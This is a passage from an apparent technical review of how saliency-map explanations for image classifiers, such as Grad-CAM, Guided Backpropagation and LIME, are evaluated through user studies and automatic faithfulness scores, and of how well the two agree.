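| Share of features mentioned that a map could highlight | 83.9% | 54.6% |

The improvement in predictions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounted to less than one extra correct answer in 14. The class scores made no significant difference, and neither maps nor scores changed how confident people were.

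Even the better result is low for these 14 pictures, because the network reported the animal in 10 of them, including four false alarms. Someone who always predicted that it would report the animal would have been right 71% of the time. Participants did not know this, and they tended to expect the network to be correct. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. The order of the pictures was not fully balanced, so Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about each kind of error.

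The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants who saw them wrote more about legs, tails and outlines, and less about backgrounds and colours. This shift may explain why noticing more features helped so little, since a map can mark a horse's legs but cannot show how much the score would fall without them, or that the picture's overall contrast made the difference. When the network misses an animal, its map may be nearly blank and give people nothing to reason from.

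Maps can also make people's predictions worse. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed 150 online workers images a classifier had mislabelled, with their correct labels, and asked them to choose the wrong label it had given. Adding saliency maps lowered their average accuracy by roughly 10%.

### When maps help, do nothing or harm

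*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies from 52 publications. It covers how well people performed, not their trust or preferences. More than half of the studies used Grad-CAM. Of the 47 studies that compared performance with and without maps, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm. The percentages total more than 100% because a study could find, for example, a benefit for one kind of picture and harm for another.

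These percentages count findings, not their size, and the review did not exclude weak studies. Only about half of the 68 reported a statistical analysis. The pattern across tasks is more informative than the totals:

| Task | Usual effect of maps |
|---|---|
| Detecting that a network relies on a shortcut | helpful |
| Learning how a network tells two similar leaves apart | helpful |
| Understanding why a network confuses two similar foxes | not helpful |
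| Classifying everyday objects | no convincing benefit |
| Diagnosing medical images | usually no benefit |
| Learning to recognise new categories, with maps as feedback | helpful |

Müller's explanation for the pattern is that a saliency map shows where the important features are, but not how the network interprets them. If a network relies on a caption or the background, the location reveals the problem. If it confuses two species of fox, the map may mark the face for both, and people still don't know what about the face led to the mistake.

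The effect also depends on whether the network is right. In tasks about the network, such as predicting its answers, maps usually helped only when it was wrong, because people could tell from them that the network had trouble with an easy picture. In tasks about the picture, such as making a diagnosis, maps helped only when the network was right. A map can do harm by making a wrong answer look well supported. In one medical study, maps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

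The review was not designed to rank methods. In one study it covers, people could tell that a network relied on an artefact in the data when they saw Grad-CAM maps, but did no better than chance with Integrated Gradients. Other studies found no difference between methods, or found that badly distorted maps did no harm. The method mattered most when participants had to recognise an object from only the parts that a map ranked highest, but people rarely use maps this way. If maps do not help with a task, improving their quality is unlikely to change the result.

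### Prior knowledge and display

People can often tell whether a prediction is right without the map, as when a clear photograph of a dog is labelled "cat". To prevent this, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used bird species and withheld the class names. People shown Grad-CAM maps believed 72.4% of correct predictions, but also 67.2% of wrong ones.

How a map is drawn can change people's judgements even when its values stay the same. Zhao and colleagues divided 90 participants into three groups, which saw Grad-CAM maps as heat maps, contour lines or thresholded masks. In each trial, participants saw nine versions of one map with different display settings, such as the threshold, and selected those that matched the object well.

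People accepted more versions of a map when it matched the object more closely, but the size of the increase depended on how the map was displayed. A rise of 0.1 in IoU was associated with about 0.8 more accepted versions for heat maps and 0.9 for contours, but only 0.4 for masks. For a picture of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heat-map versions, while another accepted three masks made from the same saliency map. People can discount faint areas in a heat map, but they can't tell which areas of a mask were faint.

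People also accepted more oversized maps when these were shown as heat maps (an average of 3.9 of the nine versions) or contours (4.2) than as masks (2.6). Showing Grad-CAM as a heat map in a study may therefore hide some imprecision that a mask would reveal.

Colour and detail can matter to experts too. In a study of bone fractures that Müller describes, the more expert radiologists benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones. The less expert ones did better with ordinary heat-map colours than with a red and blue scheme that indicated whether a fracture was present. Grad-CAM usually appears as a coloured heat map and Guided Backpropagation as a fine drawing, so a comparison between them could easily mix the effects of colour and detail with differences between the methods.

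Placing the map over the photograph makes the map easier to read, but it also gives participants information that did not come from the saliency method. *SketchXplain* (2026), which tests explanations of facial-expression classifiers, calls this an unfair leak of the input. Its experiment therefore includes the plain photograph as a reference for how well people can do with all the visual information.

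The leak matters especially when people have to name an object. A Grad-CAM map that reveals a large part of the photograph may do well because more of the object is visible. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) addresses this in a study of four methods, including Grad-CAM, in which 43 participants named objects from a heat map beside a partly hidden photograph. The researchers ensured that no rival method gained by revealing more of the picture than their own. This controls for the visible area, but people can still recognise a dog from its face even if the classifier used something else.

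*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) instead showed 200 participants pictures with at least two objects and asked which object the model was focusing on. Participants could not answer just by recognising the objects, because more than one was present. This design is better suited to maps overlaid on the picture, but it tests only whether the map points to the intended object, not whether it marks the evidence the model used.

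### Missing controls

A study can show how much of people's performance comes from the maps only if it also tests people without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues did this and found that people made more than half of their predictions correctly without maps. Selvaraju and colleagues did not do this in their reliability study, although without maps the workers would have had no basis for choosing between two networks that gave the same answer.

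The control also has to keep everything else the same. If one group classifies pictures alone and another receives both the classifier's answers and its maps, the second group may do better because of the answers. Müller left several studies out of the review because they didn't separate the benefit of the maps from the benefit of the answers.

Comparing people who see maps with people who see none does not show whether the content of the maps matters. Any bright patch might make people look longer at the picture, or make them more willing to accept the classifier's answer. Researchers can test for this with dummy maps, which look like explanations but do not come from the classifier. In one experiment covered by the review, people predicted a network's answers worse with maps that only marked eye-catching areas than with no maps, so the benefit of the real maps must have come from their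 content. In another, people estimated ages from photographs of faces about equally well with real and distorted maps, so the content made no difference, which a test of the real maps alone could not have shown.

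## Whether automatic scores predict human results

An automatic score could replace a user study if it predicted the study's result, and there are two kinds of result it might predict. It might rank saliency methods in the same order as people's performance does, which would help someone choose between Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Or it might identify which of one method's maps help people most, which would help a doctor decide whether to rely on the Grad-CAM map of a particular X-ray. A score can do the first without doing the second, as in this made-up example:

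| Method and picture | Automatic score | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Method P, dog close up | 0.8 | 70% |
| Method P, distant aeroplane | 0.6 | 80% |
| Method Q, dog close up | 0.4 | 50% |
| Method Q, distant aeroplane | 0.2 | 60% |

Method P has the higher average score (0.7 against 0.3), and people did better with it (75% against 55%), so the score ranks the methods correctly. But with each method, people did better on the picture whose map scored worse, perhaps because a distant aeroplane is easy to recognise but hard to outline.

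Rankings of a few methods can easily agree by chance. Three methods have six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings match one time in six. This applies to the 2025 comparison of Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME by Kares and colleagues. If a researcher tries four unrelated scores on three methods, the chance that at least one matches the human ranking is 52%. Six methods have 720 possible orders, so an exact match would be convincing, but a partial match may not be. A rank correlation across six methods has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

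### Naming a picture from its top-ranked pixels

The most direct comparison of the two methods is in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021). The study used 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals, with saliency maps for a ResNet-50. About 3,200 online workers first saw only the 5% of pixels that a map ranked highest, and chose a label from a short list or answered "I don't know". If they were wrong or unsure, more pixels appeared. The human score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels visible, so a high score means that people recognised the pictures from few pixels.

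Lu and colleagues also ran four automatic tests on the same maps. Two keep the top-ranked pixels and two remove them. In each pair, one test gives the altered pictures to the original network, and the other trains a new network on them and tests it on unaltered pictures.

| Test | Food, Grad-CAM | Food, Guided Backpropagation | Animals, Grad-CAM | Animals, Guided Backpropagation | Better method |
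|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, top pixels kept | 0.639 | 0.469 | 0.752 | 0.696 | Grad-CAM |
| Original network, top pixels kept | 0.669 | 0.340 | 0.619 | 0.311 | Grad-CAM |
| New network, top pixels kept | 0.667 | 0.494 | 0.627 | 0.456 | Grad-CAM |
| Original network, top pixels removed (lower is better) | 0.159 | 0.060 | 0.115 | 0.048 | Guided Backpropagation |
| New network, top pixels removed (lower is better) | 0.211 | 0.140 | 0.142 | 0.088 | Guided Backpropagation |

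Grad-CAM, which people judged better, also scores better on both tests that keep pixels, but worse on both tests that remove them. This is expected if Deletion favours fine maps and Insertion favours coarse ones. Someone who ran only one of the four tests could have reported that automatic scores match human judgement or that they contradict it, depending on the test.

The study also included SmoothGrad and the ordinary gradient. Over all four methods, the published ranks give these correlations with the human ranking:

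| Test | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, top pixels kept | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| New network, top pixels kept | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Original network, top pixels removed | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| New network, top pixels removed | 0.8 | 0.6 |

No test reproduced the human order exactly. With only four methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so most of these differences between tests are too small to show which is best. The test that removes pixels without retraining failed most clearly, ranking Grad-CAM last on both collections although people ranked it first.

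The best match between automatic and human results is encouraging, but the two tests were almost the same. Both showed a viewer the top-ranked pixels and recorded whether the viewer could name the picture, and only the viewer differed. The human task also favours Grad-CAM for a reason unrelated to the classifier. Lu and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM's top pixels form connected patches of the photograph, which convey more than the same number of scattered pixels. A program that located the food or the animal without using the classifier might have done just as well.

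Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. They showed 62 people parts of ten photographs of angry or happy faces, starting with 5% of the pixels and ending with 60%. People were most accurate with Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the ordinary gradient. The lead was largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Biessmann and Refiano then gave the same partly hidden faces to the network whose decisions the maps were meant to explain. There was no consistent ranking of the three methods in the network's results, and the ordinary gradient, which was worst for people, sometimes came out best.

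People and a network can therefore produce different results on the same task. People can recognise a smile from the edges of a mouth, but the network may respond unpredictably to scattered pixels unlike its training pictures. The experiment used only ten faces and did not include Grad-CAM, so it cannot settle how Grad-CAM compares with Guided Backpropagation.

Both studies found that people did better with Guided Backpropagation than with the ordinary gradient, but this does not show that its maps are more faithful. Guided maps reproduce the edges of a picture even when much of the network is random, and people need those edges to recognise a face or an animal. People might have done equally well with an edge detector, but neither study included one.

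### Learning to predict a classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured how well maps teach people to predict a classifier's answers. The study recruited 1,150 participants online, and the main analysis included the 720 or so who passed the attention checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Only some participants saw maps while studying, and nobody saw them during the tests, so a map could help only by teaching a rule that applied to new pictures.

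For participants who have studied K pictures, the measure of usefulness is

Utility-K = accuracy of people who studied with maps / accuracy of people who studied without maps

A value above 1 means the maps helped. The overall Utility is the area under the curve of these values, which here is close to their average. In one task, people who studied with Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three tests, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for those without maps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and the overall Utility is 1.34.

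The classifier in that task was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but used the background, such as snow or grass. A second classifier distinguished two families of leaves by details such as veins and margins. A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to learn when it went wrong. For the dogs and foxes, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so people could not do well just by recognising the animal.

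| Maps shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map of eye-catching areas | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method on the husky task, where it helped reveal the use of the background, but the least useful on the fox task. The fox ranking means little because no method had a significant effect on that task. With about 30 people per condition answering 21 questions each, a Utility value has a standard error of roughly 0.05 even if all the answers are independent. The methods differ clearly only on the husky task, and their differences on the leaf and fox tasks could be mostly chance.

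Colin and colleagues suggest that different maps suit different features. A coarse Grad-CAM map can show that a classifier uses snow, while the ordinary gradient can pick out the veins of a leaf. Colin and colleagues did not test Guided Backpropagation, whose fine maps might have suited the leaves but would probably have shown veins whether or not the classifier used them.

They then compared each method's Utility with its Deletion score, computed by removing top-ranked pixels. Methods with better Deletion scores tended, if anything, to be slightly less useful, but the relation was weak. Insertion and a third faithfulness score predicted usefulness no better. These results suggest that a good Deletion score does not guarantee a useful map. They are weaker evidence that a good score makes a map less useful, because only one task clearly separated the methods. Part of the negative relation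 may also arise because Deletion tends to favour fine maps, while the most useful map on the husky task was the coarse one.

Colin and colleagues tried two other automatic measures. The first was a map's complexity, estimated from how well it compressed as a JPEG file. The simplest maps were the most useful on the husky task, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. Simple maps may be easier to learn from, but the coarse methods also had an advantage on the husky task because the classifier used large areas of background.

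The second measure was more successful. For each method, Colin and colleagues cut out the regions that the maps marked for the two classes. They then measured how similar these regions looked, using a neural network designed to approximate human judgements of similarity. As in Müller's review, the reasoning is that a map shows where the important features are but not what they are, so it should be less useful when the marked regions look alike.

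In the published values, similarity and Utility have a correlation of about −0.75 over the 18 combinations of method and task. On the husky task, ranking the six methods by similarity reproduces their order of usefulness, apart from a tie for last place. An automatic measure can therefore predict a human result quite well, although this one estimates whether a map's content is informative to people, not whether the map is faithful.

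The finding needs testing on more tasks, because part of the correlation comes from differences between only three. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. However, in their own results, Integrated Gradients significantly improved people's predictions on the leaves despite a similarity of 0.411, which was as high as any method's on the foxes.

### Better and worse maps from one method

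Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a map with a high localisation score is more helpful than a low-scoring map from the same method, such as Grad-CAM. They recruited 320 lay participants and used two sets of pictures, one from ImageNet and one of dog breeds. Each participant saw a picture, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Most also saw one of four visual aids: a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (the search method by Fong and colleagues), a map from a salient-object detector that ignores the classifier, or the three most similar training pictures with the same label.

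| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not significant, and people did about as well with the detector, which contains no information about the classifier, as with Grad-CAM. They did significantly better with similar training pictures than with either. A smaller study of 11 machine learning experts had a similar result. The six who saw training pictures were correct 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. For dogs, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the training pictures than with the confidence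 alone.

These averages leave little for a localisation score to predict. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also looked within each method, computing the correlation between each map's score and the share of people who judged that picture correctly. They used the pointing game, IoU and the box-drawing test:

| Method and pictures | Correlation with people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.15 to 0.22 |
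| Grad-CAM, dogs | −0.12 to 0.07 |
| Extremal Perturbation, both sets | −0.12 to 0.07 |

Each correlation comes from 150 pictures, so values between about −0.16 and 0.16 are compatible with no relation. Even IoU, which has the largest correlation (0.22), accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. That correlation also does not show that better maps caused better judgements, because a large, clear object may be easy both for Grad-CAM to outline and for a person to recognise.

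The 150 pictures in each set were chosen from those the network had classified correctly, because the annotated boxes surround the object named by the true label. The right answer for the participant was therefore always "yes". The correlations test whether a well-placed map makes people more willing to accept a correct label, not whether it helps them reject a wrong one. Excluding misclassified pictures may also weaken the correlations by removing cases where the network relied on the wrong part of the picture.

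Another problem is that each correlation depends on very few answers per picture. The numbers of participants and questions work out to about two answers for each picture and visual aid. With two answers, a picture's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, even if its true value is 70%. Noise of this kind lowers a correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

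where reliability is the share of the variation in people's results that is not noise. If the reliability were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.22. The weak results therefore do not rule out a moderate relation for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but there is no sign of one in the other cases.

Kim and colleagues found the same lack of correlation in HIVE, a set of 19 studies with 950 participants in total. Some of the studies used Grad-CAM. In one task, people rated their confidence in a prediction after seeing its map. Their confidence had a near-zero correlation with the map's localisation, whether measured by the pointing game, the energy pointing game or IoU. Unlike the result from Nguyen and colleagues, this one covers both correct and wrong predictions.

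In another task, participants saw the Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes, without the class names, and tried to choose the correct one. For birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues again found no meaningful relation between people's choices and the three localisation scores. When they repeated the task on ImageNet and told people the true class of the picture, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2%. They suggest that the name may have led people to prefer the map that best covered the object, which is not always the map for the right class. The drop is small enough to be chance, but their suggestion is a reason to doubt that people need good localisation for this task.

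The correlation is stronger when people rate the maps instead of using them. *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) replaced the usual reference region with a record of human attention. Ten people per picture outlined the areas they thought best represented the object, and the researchers combined these outlines into a mask with higher values where more people agreed. In pictures of animals, the face often got the highest values. The researchers also made ordinary masks that gave every pixel of the object the same value. Another 200 people rated how well Grad-CAM maps explained the label on 100 pictures of cats and dogs.

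The ratings correlated with the maps' similarity to the attention masks (0.428) more strongly than with their similarity to the ordinary masks (0.268). Knowing which parts of an object people consider important therefore helps to predict which maps they will like. But the ratings and the similarity scores both measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

The ratings also had biases. People objected more when a map missed part of the animal than when it marked the background, and they gave every map at least three points out of ten, even when it covered only one of several animals. They also rated blocky LIME maps differently from smooth Grad-CAM maps with similar automatic scores. A single automatic score may therefore predict ratings fairly well within one method but be unreliable for comparing methods whose maps look different, such as Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation.

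### Why scores and people disagree

Noise in the human results probably explains some of the weak correlations within a method. Two answers per picture are too few to tell which maps helped, and 30 people per condition are too few to rank six methods on a task where maps make little difference. But noise can't explain the disagreement that Lu and colleagues found. People ranked Grad-CAM first and Guided Backpropagation second, while two of the four automatic tests put the two methods in the opposite order. Lu and colleagues collected ten answers for every map, and the top two methods kept their places when the data were reduced to about one answer for every three maps.

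The scores may also be poor measures of what they are supposed to measure. In September 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reported that, on breast MRI scans, the ranking of saliency methods changed substantially depending on what replaced the removed pixels. Grad-CAM had the best overall Deletion score, but another method did better when the test covered only the highest-ranked regions. On scans without lesions, the two methods had similar scores even though their maps looked noticeably different, so a doctor might draw different conclusions from maps that score about equally well.

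*DocXEval* (2026) found a similar problem in models that read documents. Some faithfulness scores agreed moderately about which explanation methods were best, but two had no correlation with any of the others. Two uncorrelated scores cannot both be good predictors of the same human result. The squares of their correlations with any third measure cannot add up to more than 1, so at most one of them can have a correlation above 0.71 with people's performance on any given task.

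Better scores would not remove the disagreement, however, because faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness are different. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 24 trained annotators for 20 explanation methods, including Grad-CAM but not Guided Backpropagation. The annotators judged, for example, whether an explanation matched how they would explain the label. Their ratings correlated only weakly with a faithfulness score based on removing pixels. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that the ratings and the score measure complementary aspects of an explanation, since the annotators could not see how the model worked. That is a good reason to expect a weak correlation, but a faulty faithfulness score would also produce one.

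In the husky task, the classifier used the background, and Grad-CAM maps helped people discover this. Those maps would have received a low localisation score against a box around the animal, because they correctly marked the background. Domeniconi and colleagues warn that people may also rate such maps poorly, and conclude that evaluation should rely on quantitative tests instead of users' opinions. Their objection applies to asking people whether a map looks right, but not to testing whether it helps them predict what the classifier will do, since a map that marked the background would do well on that test.

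If this explanation is correct, a score should predict human results better when it resembles the human task. The evidence is mixed. In the study by Lu and colleagues, Grad-CAM came first in the human task, which kept the top-ranked pixels, and in the automatic tests that did the same. It came last of the four methods when those pixels were removed without retraining. But Biessmann and Refiano showed identical faces to people and to the network, and the rankings still differed. Resemblance seems to help only if the network still works properly on the altered pictures, so the quality of the score matters too.

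Combining several scores may not predict human ratings well either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tested this for explanations that show how an input would have to change for a model to give a different answer. Individual scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings, and the correlations varied with the dataset. Models that combined several scores still explained little of the variation in ratings and often did worse as more scores were added. Saliency maps may behave differently, but combining scores that measure the wrong thing is unlikely to produce a valid one.

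A study could test all three explanations. With enough answers, it could split the participants into two random halves and use the correlation between them to measure how predictable the human results are. If one half predicts the other well but no automatic score does, noise is not the main problem. Repeating the comparison with several fills would show whether the scores are unstable. Including a classifier known to use the background would show whether a stable score is higher for maps that people find plausible than for maps that help them.

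## Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME scored by machines and people in one study

Kares and colleagues evaluated Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME with seven automatic scores and with human participants, using the same classifier and pictures. Guided Backpropagation did best on most of the scores, but people estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. The study is therefore directly relevant to whether a score could replace people in choosing between these two methods. However, the researchers appear to have treated worse values of one score as better, and parts of the design and analysis weaken their conclusions.

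### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") to explain any classifier without looking inside it. For a picture, it has five steps:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
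3. Record the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen class on each copy.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which superpixels are visible.

The fitting step looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², summed over all copies z

where f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy and π(z) is the copy's weight. *GLIME* (2023) gives a version with an extra penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Each superpixel's coefficient becomes its value in the saliency map. Here is a picture with only two superpixels, a dog's face and the grass around it:

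| Visible superpixels | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Face and grass | 0.9 |
| Face only | 0.7 |
| Grass only | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

The model 0.1 + 0.6 × face + 0.2 × grass fits all four copies exactly, so the face gets a weight of 0.6 and the grass gets 0.2.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out, however, that if a classifier is highly non-linear even near the picture in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no set of superpixels can explain because the tint covers the whole picture.

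LIME's map also depends on how the program divides the picture into superpixels, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls this step crucial. LIME uses no gradients, so it does not share Guided Backpropagation's particular tendency to highlight edges. But superpixels group similar pixels, so their borders tend to follow edges in the picture whether or not the classifier uses those edges.

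### What people did with the maps

The main analyses cover 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology. About half had no experience with saliency maps. Each person read an explanation of one of the three methods, answered questions to check that they understood it, and then saw maps from that method only.

The researchers used a ResNet-50 classifier and picked 12 ImageNet classes at random. For each class, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class's pictures the network classified correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs of the same class the network would get right. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust on five-point scales.

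| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation, difference from Grad-CAM | LIME, difference from Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Trustworthiness of the classifier | 3.74 | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| Average error in accuracy estimates | 18.1 points | +2.2 points (p = 0.03) | +3.2 points (p < 0.01) |
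| Wrong predictions for single pictures | 37% | +2 points (p = 0.12) | +3 points (p < 0.01) |

None of the differences in ratings was significant. For Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, the confidence intervals exclude differences of more than about 0.4 points on the five-point scales, but the study could easily have missed smaller ones. The researchers planned for about 174 participants, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect (f = 0.175). The standard calculation for three groups gives about 320, so the study had only a roughly even chance of detecting such an effect.

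Grad-CAM's advantage over Guided Backpropagation is small, and it is clear only for the accuracy estimates. If the network was right about 70% of the pictures in a class, a typical Grad-CAM user might say 52% or 88%, and a typical Guided Backpropagation user might say 50% or 90%. On single pictures, Guided Backpropagation users made one or two more mistakes in 72 predictions. Kares and colleagues first registered a prediction that people would do best with Guided Backpropagation, because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces. They dropped it after finding that research on this was more divided than they had assumed.

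It is also unclear whether any of the maps helped, because the study had no group without maps. Most of the studies that Müller reviewed included a comparison without explanations. Kares and colleagues describe the error rates of 37% to 40% as only slightly better than chance, which assumes that chance is 50%. But a ResNet-50 classifies about three-quarters of ImageNet pictures correctly, so if the 72 pictures were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

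A class score might have been more useful than any map for this task. In one experiment that Müller describes, scores let people adjust their level of agreement with an AI according to its confidence, but saliency maps did not.

### The seven automatic scores

Kares and colleagues scored the maps that participants saw, which came from 36 photographs. Three of the scores, Insertion, Deletion and Monotonicity, were meant to measure faithfulness. Monotonicity restores pixels as Insertion does, but measures how well the map's values correlate with the classifier's probability as they return. Average sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly. Entropy and Sparseness measure how concentrated a map is, and the energy pointing game measures localisation. The best value in each row, according to the published directions, is in bold:

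| Score | Better, as published | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Entropy | lower | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Sparseness | lower | **0.428** | 0.808 | 0.556 |
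| Energy pointing game | higher | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

Guided Backpropagation leads on four scores, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. Insertion and Deletion favour different methods, as is usual when a smooth map is compared with a fine one. Guided Backpropagation beats Grad-CAM on the energy score, although Grad-CAM had clearly beaten it in the ordinary pointing game. This is possible because a coarse blob can have its highest point on the object and still spill over the edge of the box, while a thin outline of the object stays inside.

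None of the seven scores ranks the methods in the same order as the estimates of people's accuracy, which put Grad-CAM first, Guided Backpropagation second and LIME third. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it may seem, because with only three methods, seven independent scores unrelated to people's performance would all miss that order 28% of the time. The difference in accuracy between Guided Backpropagation and LIME was also not significant. The differences in score rest on few pictures, and some are tiny, such as LIME's lead of 0.009 over Grad-CAM on sensitivity.

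### Which way the Sparseness score runs

Kares and colleagues describe Sparseness as counting the non-zero values in a map, so that a low score means a concise map. But they computed it with Quantus, whose documentation describes Sparseness as a Gini index of the map's absolute values and lists higher scores as better.

The Gini index is best known as a measure of income inequality. For n pixels, sorted from the smallest absolute value a₁ to the largest aₙ, it is

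Gini = Σ (2k − n − 1) aₖ / (n Σ aₖ), with both sums over all pixels k

The score is 0 when all pixels have the same value and approaches 1 when all the value is in a single pixel. It comes from *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* by Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), who also treat higher scores as a sign of greater sparsity.

Entropy runs the other way. As DEEL's *Complexity* page sets out for another software toolkit, it divides each absolute value by the total, giving shares pₖ, and computes

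entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Three maps of four pixels show how the two scores move:

| Map values | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4 | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0.75 | 0 |

A concentrated map has a high Gini index and a low entropy, and the published averages fit this pattern. Guided Backpropagation has the highest Sparseness and the lowest entropy, Grad-CAM has the lowest Sparseness and the highest entropy, and LIME is in between on both. The Sparseness values also all lie between 0 and 1, whereas a count of non-zero pixels would usually be in the thousands. Unless Kares and colleagues changed the Quantus code, the arrow in their table points the wrong way.

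Assuming the maps were 224 pixels square, Grad-CAM's average entropy equals that of a map spread evenly over about 36,000 of its 50,176 pixels. The equivalent figure is about 25,000 pixels for LIME and about 11,000 for Guided Backpropagation. It would be odd to call Grad-CAM's maps the sparsest, since by this measure they are the most spread out of the three.

With the arrow corrected, Guided Backpropagation leads on five of the seven scores, and Grad-CAM leads only on Insertion. The correction widens the disagreement between the scores and the human results, so the error does not weaken the study's main finding.

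The fifth win may not reflect the quality of guided maps, because neither Sparseness nor entropy uses the classifier. A single white dot in the corner of every picture would get a nearly perfect result on both. *GANMEX* (2020) used the Gini index to compare explanations of why a model chose one class over another. One version of Integrated Gradients was about as sparse as the best methods, but the researchers suspected that some of its sparseness came from wrongly hiding key features.

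### Scores and estimates within each method

Kares and colleagues also tested whether people estimated a class's accuracy better when its maps scored better. They fitted a separate statistical model for each combination of score and method, 21 in all. Each model predicts the error in a participant's estimate from the average score of the three maps on display. It includes a random intercept for each participant to allow for some people being worse at the task.

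The coefficients below show how many points the error changes when the score rises by 1. An asterisk marks p < 0.05. The second column gives the expected sign if better maps go with better estimates, using the corrected direction for Sparseness.

| Score | Expected sign | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | − | −6.85 | 0.54 | 9.54* |
| Deletion | + | 2.36 | 43.43* | 24.32* |
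| Monotonicity | − | −5.53 | 32.37* | −0.86 |
| Average sensitivity | + | −305.60* | −1.63 | −95.04* |
| Entropy | + | −15.26* | 9.03* | −1.38 |
| Sparseness | − | 13.97 | −46.33* | −13.33* |
| Energy pointing game | − | −13.80* | −17.78* | −5.38 |

A rise of 0.1 in the energy pointing game score went with an error 1.4 points smaller for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller for Guided Backpropagation. A Deletion score that was better by 0.05 went with an error 2.2 points smaller for Guided Backpropagation and 1.2 points smaller for LIME, with no clear difference for Grad-CAM. The sizes of coefficients in different rows are not comparable because the scores have different ranges. For the score with a coefficient of −305.60, a change of 0.01 corresponds to only 3 points.

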